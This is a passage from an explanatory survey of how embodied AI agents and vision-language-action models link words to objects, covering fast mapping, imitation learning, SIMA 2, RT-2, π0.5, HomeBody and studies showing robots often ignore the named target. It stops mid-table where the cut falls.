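The 2017 agents needed thousands of episodes before they showed any sign of knowing a word. Young children, by contrast, can link a new word to an unfamiliar object after hearing it once, which psychologists call fast mapping. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) designed a task that an agent can solve only by fast mapping.

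Each episode has two phases. In the discovery phase, the agent explores a room with three everyday objects. When it looks directly at one, the simulator labels the object with a made-up word, as in "This is a dax". Once the agent has heard all three names, or after 30 seconds, the simulator moves the agent and the objects to new random positions. In the instruction phase, the simulator gives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax", and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the first object it lifts is the right one. The agent also earns 0.1 for each object it visits during discovery.

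The simulator reassigns the names at random in every episode, so a teddy bear might be a dax in one and a blicket in the next. Training therefore has to produce a general procedure for remembering which name goes with which object and using that information a minute later, because a meaning of "dax" stored in the network's weights would be useless.

Hill and colleagues built a memory for this purpose and named it dual-coding memory, after a psychological theory that people store words and images separately. At every step, the agent writes an entry whose key is a vector for the words it is receiving and whose value is a vector for what it sees. Lookup works much like attention. The network computes a query from the current instruction, the current view and its internal state, then combines the values whose keys match the query best.

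Suppose the memory holds "This is a dax" with a view of a teddy bear, "This is a blicket" with a view of a vase, and a third name with a view of a cup. The instruction "Pick up a dax" produces a query whose similarities to the three keys are, say, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, so the result is mostly the image code for the teddy bear. The agent can then look for something in the room that resembles that view.

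The researchers compared this memory with three alternatives. One was a plain LSTM. Another, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), has a separate store but merges words and image into a single vector before writing. The last was a Transformer that attends to a window of past steps. They trained each with and without reconstruction, an auxiliary task in which the network reproduces the current image and words from its internal state. Accuracy after a billion training steps, averaged over five runs, was as follows, where guessing gives 33%:

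| Memory | Reward only | Reward and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 33% | 61% |
| DNC | 34% | 64% |
| Transformer, 1,024 steps | 32% | 98% |
| Dual-coding, 1,024 entries | 33% | 98% |
| Transformer, 100 steps | not reported | 73% |
| Dual-coding, 100 entries | not reported | 98% |

Agents trained on reward alone did no better than guessing, whichever type of memory they used, as in the rooms Hermann and colleagues built. With reconstruction, accuracy varied widely between runs for the LSTM and the DNC, so some runs probably learned the task while others stayed near chance.

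The Transformer's score of 98% shows that a network can learn words from one exposure without a purpose-built memory. Its attention can learn to take keys from the words and values from the image, as the dual-coding memory does. The advantage of the dual-coding memory is that it can be smaller. When the researchers cut both memories to the length of an episode, about 100 steps, only the dual-coding agent remained reliable. With a rule to write to memory only when the words changed, it worked with 20 entries. In a second simulated world, with two objects to choose from, the dual-coding agent averaged 80% and mastered the task in only two of five runs.

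An agent trained on 20 different objects handled unfamiliar ones almost perfectly, but its accuracy dropped when rooms held more objects than in training. After training with three per room, it scored about 70% with five and 50% with eight, though guessing would give only 20% and 12.5%. It also had more trouble applying a new name to other objects in the same category. After learning "dax" from one object, it found a different example of that kind only 55% of the time. Training that required this step raised its success rate to 88%.

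The researchers then combined new names with words whose meanings had stayed fixed throughout training, such as "put" and "box". They added a large box and a bed to the room, and in the instruction phase told the agent to "put the dax in the box". The agent had to recall which object had been called "dax" moments earlier. It was nearly perfect if its training had included putting newly named objects somewhere. If it had only lifted newly named objects, and had practised putting with ordinary names, it made some errors but still did far better than chance.

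An agent in a real house wouldn't receive the 0.1 rewards given during discovery, but the task was too hard to learn without them. Hill and colleagues replaced them with a reward for novelty, calculated from how much the current words and view differ from those already in memory. The dual-coding agent then learned to seek out object names that it might need later. The DNC agent did not, presumably because a new name barely stands out once the network has merged it with the image.

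### Learning from people in a playroom

In all these experiments, a program checks whether the agent succeeded. That works for "pick up a dax" but not for "tidy up" or "put it near the bed". *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, used examples from people instead. Two players controlled robots in a simulated room full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects" and wrote an instruction or question of their own. The other, the solver, carried out the instruction or answered the question. The researchers collected 610,608 of these episodes, about two years of play, with 320,144 different setter messages. All communication was typed, so the agents never had to understand speech.

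The basic training method is behavioural cloning, in which the network learns to predict what the person did next. The loss for an episode is

−Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, the o's are everything the player has seen and read so far, and π is the probability that the network gives to that action. Each step therefore adds the surprisal of the person's action, the measure that Wu and colleagues applied to words.

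An agent trained to imitate recordings of people makes small mistakes, which lead it to views that the recordings don't contain, and there it makes larger mistakes. To counter this, the researchers added auxiliary tasks, such as judging whether an instruction and a view came from the same episode. They also trained a second network to tell people's recordings from the agent's, and rewarded the agent whenever that network classified its behaviour as human. In half of these practice episodes, they replayed a human setter's instruction in the room where it was first given and let the agent respond.

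Raters then watched recordings and judged whether the solver had done what the setter asked:

| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning, without images | 2.3% |
| Cloning | 20.1% |
| Cloning with auxiliary tasks | 37.3% |
| Also rewarded for human-like behaviour | 46.8% |
| Also trained on replayed instructions | 57.0% |
| People | over 90% |

The blind baseline scored 2.3%, so the agent can't get far by guessing from the instructions. In live sessions with people, the best agent succeeded 59.0% of the time (60.1% on instructions and 57.3% on questions). The researchers also removed every training episode that contained an orange duck, but kept other orange things and other ducks. When asked to lift an orange duck or name its colour, an agent trained on the remaining data did almost as well as one trained on all the data.

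Its successor, the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA), learned from 2.94 years of play in a house with several rooms. According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), it succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, about three quarters of the human rate. MIA could not handle entirely new words without new data. It needed about an hour of demonstrations to learn "clear", meaning to remove everything from a surface, and just under 12 hours to learn "drum", a new object. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reports that an agent without the earlier training learned both words much more slowly.

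### Why people did the scoring

Judging agents by hand is slow, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) explains why faster measures were inadequate. How well a network predicts people's actions is a poor guide to its success, because doing nothing is by far the most common action and a decisive grab may occur only once. Scripted tests need rules for every case. A program that checks "lift the table" needs a rule for how high, and one that checks for the answer "blue" may reject "light blue".

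People give easier instructions to weaker agents, so live scoring probably makes those agents look better than they are and may understate the gaps between agents. The researchers instead replayed the beginning of a recorded interaction and then let each agent take over from the same point. Raters marked the resulting videos, which took less than a sixth of the human time. In one example, the setter said "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". A failing agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. It had recognized some of the words but not how they fitted together, the same weakness that CLIP showed in caption tests.

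*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also used people's judgements as a source of reward. Raters watched recordings and made about 5.1 million marks at moments when the solver moved towards the goal or away from it. A network learned to give each moment a score U that rises after a positive mark and falls after a negative one. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U. If the setter asks for a row of yellow fruits, the agent gets a positive reward as soon as it picks up a yellow fruit and a negative reward if it picks up a red one. This addresses the scarcity of reward that had stopped the 2017 agent from learning.

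With this reward added to imitation, the agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions, about 92–93% of the human rate. An agent rewarded by scripted tests did well on those tests but poorly on instructions people made up. Repeated rounds of feedback helped further on a single task, building towers. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that the imitation agent scored 28%, rising to 57% after one round and 72% after two, compared with 61% for people. Answers to questions improved less than movements did.

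### From scratch to pretrained models

Reward alone was a poor way to start training. DeepMind reports that without the imitation phase, its agents moved at random and typed nonsense, which gave people almost nothing to judge. Imitation solved that problem but required a lot of human data. The project collected more than 25 years of interaction from hundreds of participants, all in one kind of simulated house, and MIA's language was still far narrower than that of models trained on web text.

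*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes starting from large models pretrained on internet data as a remedy, and much of the field went on to do this. Google DeepMind (2024) trained an agent, SIMA, across nine commercial video games, and its successor, SIMA 2, incorporates the company's Gemini model, according to *Watch Google DeepMind’s new AI agent learn to play video games*. A pretrained VLM already links many words to pictures of the things they name, so developers who start from one don't need 12 hours of demonstrations to introduce a drum and can use the agent's experience to teach it to act.

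## Turning pretrained vision-language models into agents

An agent built on a pretrained VLM learns most of its word-object links from web data and learns to act from a much smaller collection of robot or game recordings. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that the first version of DeepMind's game-playing agent, SIMA, had pretrained vision but learned language from scratch, so it understood only the words in its annotated gameplay. SIMA 2 starts from a Gemini model and follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data is in English.

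A vision-language model (VLM) produces text, which has to be turned into movements to control an agent. A network can link "mug" to the right patches of the image and still send the gripper to the bowl if the part that produces movements doesn't use that link. Some developers train the VLM to output robot movements directly, others train it to use a keyboard and mouse in virtual worlds, and others leave it unchanged and let it call ready-made movement programs.

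### Movements written as numbers

Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, established the vision-language-action model (VLA) as a type of system. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces RT-2 to an earlier Google model, PaLM-E, which generated commands from images of a scene, such as "move the blue block to the left". A smaller model then turned the commands into movements. For RT-2, Google removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to generate the movements directly.

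RT-2 receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, and outputs a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number marks whether the task is finished, the next three control the gripper's position, the next three its rotation, and the last how far it opens. Each number after the first stands for a bin, as in some VLMs' box coordinates. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and RT-2 outputs another string. A simple task can take dozens of rounds.

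To teach the model these strings, Google had people steer 13 robots by remote control in three test kitchens for 17 months, which produced more than 130,000 demonstrations. The researchers then put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photographs of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although none of the demonstrations had involved her. The demonstrations had taught it to move one thing to another, but the link between the name and the face must have come from the web.

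A robot choosing at random among the three photographs would also reach Swift a third of the time, so the story illustrates the transfer but is weak evidence for it. RT-2 reports broader gains on unfamiliar objects, scenes and instructions. However, web pages show many new objects but contain no gripper commands, so they can't teach the robot a kind of movement that is missing from its demonstrations.

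RT-2 predicts the tokens for its next movement from both the instruction and the image. These tokens encode the movement as numbers and don't name the object, so the output alone doesn't show whether the robot is heading for a picture of Tom Cruise or one of Taylor Swift. Training rewards the model only for matching the demonstrator's numbers. If every demonstration in front of a certain drawer ended with opening it, the model could learn to predict the numbers from the image alone, without using the instruction. Researchers have since found this failure in several vision-language-action models (VLAs).

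### A separate network for movement

RT-2 generates the numbers in its commands one at a time, which is too slow for smooth movement. An arm that takes 50 commands a second, with seven numbers in each, would need 350 tokens a second. The robotics company Physical Intelligence avoided this problem in its 2025 VLA, π0.5.

The VLM inside π0.5 turns the camera images into image tokens and the instruction into text tokens. A second, smaller network produces the movements. Its tokens represent a short stretch of future movement, called an action chunk, and draw information from the image and text tokens through attention. The network computes all the commands in the chunk together.

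It does so by flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a usable movement. In training, the computer takes a recorded movement a, draws random noise ε, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

xₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture, the time and the information from the VLM, and learns to output the difference a − ε, which points from the noise to the movement. A robot at work has no recorded movement to aim for, so the network starts from fresh noise and repeats this update until t reaches 1:

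x₍ₜ₊δ₎ = xₜ + δ·v(xₜ, t, o)

The new values are the old values plus a small step of size δ in the direction v that the network predicts. The letter o stands for all the information available to the robot, including the images and the instruction.

The gripper's sideways position can be written as a number from −1 at the far left to 1 at the far right. If the mug is at 0.30, the noise is 0.80, and the step size δ is 0.1, a network that predicts perfectly gives v = 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. The first step then takes the value from 0.80 to 0.75, and nine more steps bring it to 0.30. If the instruction names a bowl at −0.40 instead, the same noise should give v = −1.20 and a first step to 0.68. The instruction affects the result only through v, so if training leaves v insensitive to the noun, both instructions send the gripper to the same place.

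Starting from random noise helps when a request allows several right movements. If two identical mugs stand at −0.40 and 0.40, and the people in the recordings sometimes took one and sometimes the other, a network trained to give a single best guess would average them and reach for the gap at 0. A flow-matching network ends up at one mug or the other, depending on the noise. The robot grasps a mug cleanly, but a person who wanted a particular one gets no warning that the instruction was ambiguous, because the robot moves equally smoothly toward either mug.

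π0.5 does put some of its work into words. Given a broad request, such as to clean a kitchen, the VLM first writes the next step, for example to pick up a plate, and the movement network then acts on that step. An engineer can read the step and see whether the model chose a sensible object. The text can still be right while the gripper goes elsewhere, since the movement network has to find the plate in the image again. Physical Intelligence also mixed web tasks, such as captioning pictures and locating objects, into the training, which gives the VLM practice with the names of things while it learns to move.

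### Playing through a keyboard and mouse

SIMA 2 acts in video games and research simulations through the controls that a person would use. It receives the video, the instruction and its own earlier messages, but no hidden information about the state of the game. It writes structured text, which a program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. This text can also contain a reply to the user or private reasoning.

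The SIMA Team started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast member of Google's model family, and trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned to imitate gameplay in seven commercial games and three research environments, one of which is the playroom from DeepMind's earlier work. The researchers mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model would keep its general abilities.
2. For a small set of good examples, the larger Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning and dialogue that would fit each action, because recordings of people playing contain neither.
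3. The agent practised tasks with a checkable outcome and received a reward for completing them or for answering a question about the scene correctly.

The gameplay came with two kinds of language, which are not equally good for grounding. Some players recorded themselves and described their actions afterwards, so the descriptions fit the actions but did not cause them. Other sessions paired a setter with a solver, as in the playroom, so the words came first and the solver's actions depended on them.

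Gemini lets the agent work out which object an instruction means when the instruction only hints at it. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote privately that this meant the red house down the street on the right, and went there. In another game, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of, a simple case of embodied question answering. The agent walked up to one, found the answer in text that the game displayed, and replied that they were plants containing carbon.

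In the training games, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate and came close to experienced human players, though it remained clearly weaker at combat and gathering resources. The tests started from saved positions that were not in the training data. For many tasks in commercial games, a program judged success by reading text on the screen. The SIMA Team made these checks stricter than before by requiring the text to stay up for several seconds. Some tasks also required the agent to stop once it had finished, so an agent that reached the goal by chance and ran past it would fail. The human scores are on the low side because the players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds.

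Two games that SIMA 2 had never played give more evidence of how well it connects words to objects. In ASKA, a Viking village-building game, the first SIMA struggled to recognize a campfire because it looked different from the ones it had trained on. SIMA 2 spotted something in the distance, wrote that it might be a campfire, went to check, and reported that it had found one. In Minecraft, the first SIMA completed only two of 50 kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. The web is full of Minecraft pictures and guides, so Gemini had probably learned a good deal about the game in advance. It is less likely to have learned as much about ASKA, which has been on sale only since June 2024, but SIMA 2 beat its predecessor there too, by more than ten points.

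For comparison, the researchers recruited video game players who had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, these players succeeded on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team takes this as a sign that SIMA 2 initially approaches human performance in a new game, but the comparison favors the agent. The team notes that people learn a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks, after which the baseline no longer applies. People also tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agent failed because it explored poorly.

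Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the more capable Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable effort on the prompts. So pretraining alone did not produce an agent that could play. After all three stages, the trained model scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but the last two are larger than that description suggests. None of the three tests measures whether the model still links words to the right objects, so the evidence that it kept this ability comes from its behaviour in new games.

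### Practice with an automatic judge

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model generates a task, based on the current scene, that the agent can probably complete. The agent tries it, and a second Gemini model scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

The SIMA Team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks, putting out a campfire or approaching a rain collector. At the start, the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game.

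These scores are weaker evidence because they come from the judge that supplied the training signal, on tasks the agent had practised. The judge also decides which object a word refers to. If it mistook another barrel for a rain collector, it would reward the agent for walking to that barrel, and the score would rise while the link between word and object got worse. In a separate trial without this weakness, the researchers manually gave a series of instructions to an agent that had practised on proposed tasks. Within an hour it had progressed far enough to build a shelter, much further than the original SIMA 2.

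Practice in one kind of place also helped the agent in another. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, generated explorable, photorealistic scenes for it. The agent practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and was then tested in natural landscapes, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. It improved on most of the test tasks, although they mainly involved finding the way to something and required little handling of objects.

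SIMA 2 often connects words to objects in its written reasoning, which a person can read. It can still write about the red house and then press keys that don't steer towards it. It can also lose track of objects, because it has to react quickly and so considers only a short stretch of recent history. An object it saw some minutes ago may no longer be in its input. Adding Gemini Pro as a slower supervisor helps. Every so often, Gemini Pro reviews the recent video, gives SIMA 2 its next instruction, and writes a summary for itself to read at the next review.

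### Understanding the request but not the movement

Untrained Gemini may have scored low because it failed to find the objects, or because it found them but couldn't work out the key presses. *ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks into a similar question for robots. It uses real robot data to test VLMs on actions at three levels, from the instruction down to the physical movement. For a mug, the top level might be "pick up the mug", the middle level "move forward and left, then tilt the gripper down", and the bottom level the distances and angles themselves.

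The models had the most trouble at the middle level, where the words describe a path through space and the model has to combine several directions and relate them to a three-dimensional scene that it sees only as a flat picture. Mistakes at the top level were mostly in perception, while those at the bottom were mostly in reasoning about geometry and physics. So a model may pick out the right mug but be unable to tell which way the gripper should go.

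ActionEQA also tests whether models can infer which action led from one scene to another and predict what an action would lead to. Models were better at inferring the action, which is a disadvantage for an agent that has to choose a movement before it can see the result. Richer visual input did not simply make the questions easier, because it also required more spatial reasoning.

The test is limited for VLAs because it measures only whether a model can answer questions about movements. A person can ride a bicycle without being able to say which way to turn the handlebars to start a left turn, and training on demonstrations may likewise teach a VLA to make movements it can't explain. For a VLM without such training, however, the result suggests that the model should pick the object and other software should handle the geometry.

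### A general model that calls movement skills

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to find out whether a capable general model still needs a trained VLA between its reasoning and the robot's basic skills. Astra chooses from a small library of skills for walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down and opening a drawer. It receives the result of each skill before choosing the next. This design is closer to PaLM-E, which uses a separate model for movement, than to RT-2.

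Before any task, the robot explores the kitchen, recording camera images and laser scans while Astra chooses where to look. The system keeps selected images, called key frames, along with the robot's position when it took each one. Astra also uses the recordings to build a three-dimensional copy of the room in a simulator.

Leiphone's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* explains that a key frame might show a medicine bottle at the lower right, but to walk there the robot needs a position such as 4.2 metres ahead and 1.1 metres to the left. Laser measurements tie the photographs to a map in metres, so Astra can recognize the bottle in an old picture and send the robot back to that part of the room.

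For each skill, Astra supplies only a few values:

| Skill | What Astra supplies | What the robot's own software does |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | A destination on the map and a point to face | Plans a route and follows it |
| Pick up | A point in the current camera image, and which hand to use | Outlines the object at that point, measures its distance, plans the grasp and moves the arm |
| Put down | A release point in space, the hand and a release distance | Moves the arm there and lets go |

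To pick up a mug, Astra outputs two numbers between 0 and 1,000 that mark a point in the image, the same kind of answer used in pointing tests for VLMs. A segmentation program outlines the object at that point, and a pair of cameras measures its distance. Other programs plan the grip and check the arm's whole path for collisions. While the arm moves, the system tracks the object and corrects the approach, because the robot's body sways and an error of a few centimetres can spoil a grasp. If the hand closes on nothing, the grasping skill tries another grip or moves the robot. After a limited number of failed attempts, it reports the reason for the failure to Astra, which can choose a different object or plan.

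This division also compensates for Astra's slow responses. Astra needs seconds to respond, whereas the arms take 250 commands a second and the whole-body controller updates 50 times a second. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that an attempt to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second lasted only five seconds because the model was too slow. In HomeBody, the delays cause pauses between skills.

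Huh and colleagues gave the robot two requests in the kitchen, a room from which the system had no training data. The first was to gather the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. The second was to fetch some forgotten medicine and throw out a carton on the way. The medicine was out of sight, so Astra used the stored key frames to work out which drawer it was in. The robot opened the drawer, handed the medicine to the person and threw away the carton with its other hand. The videos show that the system can do both tasks, but not how often it succeeds.

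Astra connects a word to an object by marking a point on an image. This makes mistakes easier to trace than in RT-2 or π0.5, because anyone can look at the image and see what lies under the point. The steps after that use only geometry, not the word, so if Astra marks the wrong bottle, the tracking steers the hand accurately to that bottle. A key frame can also go out of date if someone moves the medicine after the robot has explored. Some instructions also require skills the robot lacks. Without a skill for wiping, the robot can't wipe the table, even though Astra can recognize the table and understand the instruction.

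Developers can add skills, and models have begun to help. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), which studied the model on a robot in a simulated and a real elevator lobby, describes how Astra wrote its own routine for correcting a movement with camera feedback. The researchers then turned the routine into reusable skills. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) builds this kind of learning into a benchmark of ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated G1 humanoid. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

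### How reliable the general models are

The SIMA Team concluded from Gemini's 3.2% and 7.0% that competent action requires specialized training, but Astra's success with robot arms qualifies that conclusion. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Astra used a cheap arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture, after five iterations. An important difference is that a robot arm can wait while the model thinks, whereas a game carries on.

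Success counts are still scarce and often come from few attempts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra followed instructions that involved relations between objects, such as putting batteries on the nearest plates or stacking cups on the one marked X. It succeeded on every attempt, but made only one or two attempts at each task. An arm that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed on both of two attempts about one time in six.

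Huxiu reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The article attributes the difference to weak control of fine contact and force. If that is right, Astra probably identified the piece and the slot correctly in most of the failures, so an overall success rate would understate how well it links words to objects.

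### When the object is out of view

HomeBody's key frames address a weakness of many VLAs. *Memory before Goal* (2026) points out that a VLA which receives only the current image, the robot's own state and the instruction cannot respond to something that has left the view. In its test for humanoid robots, a cue appears briefly, and the robot must remember it for roughly 13 to 23 seconds after it disappears. In about 41% of the steps, the vanished cue is the only evidence for the right action. If the cue showed which of two closed boxes holds the mug, nothing such a VLA receives afterward would show what "mug" refers to.

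Adding memory to the network has helped only a little so far. *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026) tested five VLAs with different kinds of memory on six simulated household tasks that combine moving around with handling objects. The best succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, compared with 1.8% for a VLA without memory, and three of the tasks went unsolved.

General models that keep their past images in their input seem to remember more easily. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Astra covered coloured blocks with cups and later returned to the right places and removed the cups. Yet good memory did not make long tasks reliable, because the model also had to foresee which steps depended on others. Pictures stored with map positions, as in HomeBody, can also remain useful when a room's appearance changes. In *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), another G1 controlled by Astra visited a bed,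 went to an area with fruit and vegetables, and returned to the same bed after the researchers had switched off some of the lights.

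## Whether robots act on the words they are given

People usually record robot demonstrations by setting up a scene, performing the same task in it dozens of times, and moving on to another scene. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can then predict the right movement from the picture alone. For example, if every demonstration in a scene opens the same drawer, the model can learn to open it without using the instruction. Testing the model on the same tasks in the same scenes won't show whether the words had any effect.

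### When the picture gives away the task

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA in the usual way and another without instructions, much as a blind baseline is trained without images. They ran both on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. The model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the ordinary model 47.8%. If each model made 50 attempts per task, chance alone could explain the gap. The results show that a robot can do these tasks without instructions, though the ordinary model may still have used them.

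Lian and colleagues express the problem as a limit on what the words can contribute:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the picture v is known. The right side is the entropy of the instruction given the picture, which measures in bits how hard it is to guess the instruction from the picture alone. If every scene comes with only one task, the entropy is 0 and training does not reward using the words. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

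Both situations occur in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects, and on which researchers train and test many VLAs. It has four suites of ten tasks. In three of them, nearly every task has its own scene, while all ten tasks in the Goal suite share one. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, calculated the entropy of each suite, and Lian and colleagues trained models on LIBERO with and without instructions:

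| LIBERO suite | Entropy of the task given the scene | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 bits | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 0 bits | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 0.2 bits | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 3.3 bits | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On the Goal suite, the model without instructions did about as well as a robot that picked one of the ten tasks at random. On the other suites, a success rate above 90% is almost no evidence that a model uses its instructions.

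Training on recordings from more varied real settings reduces the problem but may not remove it. Lian and colleagues trained models with and without instructions on two large collections of real robot data. The final training loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without them. They call these losses comparable, but the second is more than 50% higher than the first, so the words helped to predict the movements.

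Trained models with similar scores also differ greatly in how much they rely on the picture. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) withheld the instructions at test time from three VLAs that had each succeeded on at least 94% of LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 69.1%, π0.5 on 51.7% and its predecessor π0 on 18.5%.

### A new name in the same scene

Tests that remove the instruction can't show whether a robot would follow a different one. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept each scene the same and changed the target named in the instruction. In a scene from LIBERO's Object suite, for example, "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The new target was in view and within reach, and it appeared in the training data.

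The tests covered two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The two VLAs also controlled real robots in six scenes. The table gives the share of attempts in which the arm clearly went for each object and the share in which it completed the task with that object.

| Setting | Model | Went for the new target | Completed with the new target | Went for the old target | Completed with the old target |
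|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In most cases, the robots skilfully performed a task that nobody had requested. World-action models made the same mistake, despite their extra training in predicting how a scene will change.

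Fang and colleagues found the same pattern with LIBERO-CF, an altered version of LIBERO that pairs familiar scenes with new but feasible instructions. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of attempts and the original task's object in 65.6%. When the researchers removed the original object from one group of scenes, the three VLAs' average rate of touching the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and their average task success rose from 20% to 40%. The original object had therefore been drawing the arm away from the named one.

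### What random words and probes reveal

Jiang and colleagues also tried instructions that made no sense. In one version, they replaced the names of objects with random nouns. In another, they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence of the type "The rusty clock is resting next to the pillow." They counted an attempt as a success if the robot did the original task, so a high score means that the nonsense made little difference. These are the results for π0.5:

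| LIBERO suite | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |

The random sentences lowered the scores of all four models in every suite, so the models do respond to language. Which object the words name matters little, however, since random nouns lowered scores much less wherever the scene alone showed what the task was. The result for the Object suite is less reliable because some of its instructions probably kept the name of their target. The list of replaced words contains "basket" but not "milk", "ketchup" or "soup".

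The researchers then tested whether the two VLAs represented the new target internally. They averaged the vectors for the instruction's tokens at each layer and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the named object. The probe's accuracy was close to perfect, even though the arm usually went for something else.

The probe result rules out the explanation that the network had discarded the name. It is weak evidence of grounding, because the name was in the instruction and a classifier can recover it without any information about where the object is. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that the probe does not show that the network uses the name or has linked it to the right part of the image.

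Researchers compared π0.5's vectors before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of task demonstrations. They split the vectors into 12 components and measured how much each one varied with the scene and with the named target. After fine-tuning, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the target from the second layer on. The vectors still encoded the target's name, but it accounted for less of the difference between one instruction's vectors and another's. This is consistent with the arm's behaviour but does not establish what caused it.

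### Moving the object and renaming it

An arm that returns to a familiar place might do so for either of two reasons. The scene may have triggered the usual task, whatever the instruction. Or the instruction may have triggered a memorized movement towards the place where the named object stood in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, call these the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut. They separated them by combining two changes, which they took from LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO:

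| What drives the arm | The named object has moved | The instruction names another object in an unchanged scene |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | Goes to the old place | Goes to the original task's object |
| Instruction shortcut | Goes to the old place | Goes to where the newly named object stood in training |
| Grounding | Goes to the object's new place | Goes to the newly named object where it stands now |

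Moving the object shows whether a robot is grounding the word or using a shortcut, but not which shortcut it is using. Naming a different object in the instruction can show which one, provided that object isn't already where it was during training.

Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was heading even if it then dropped the object. When they swapped the named object with another one, five of the six VLAs closed at the old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the right object. π0.5 closed at the old place in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42. When they changed the name instead, the models divided into two groups:

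| Model | Episodes | Closed at the original task's place | Closed at the new target's training place | Closed on the new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
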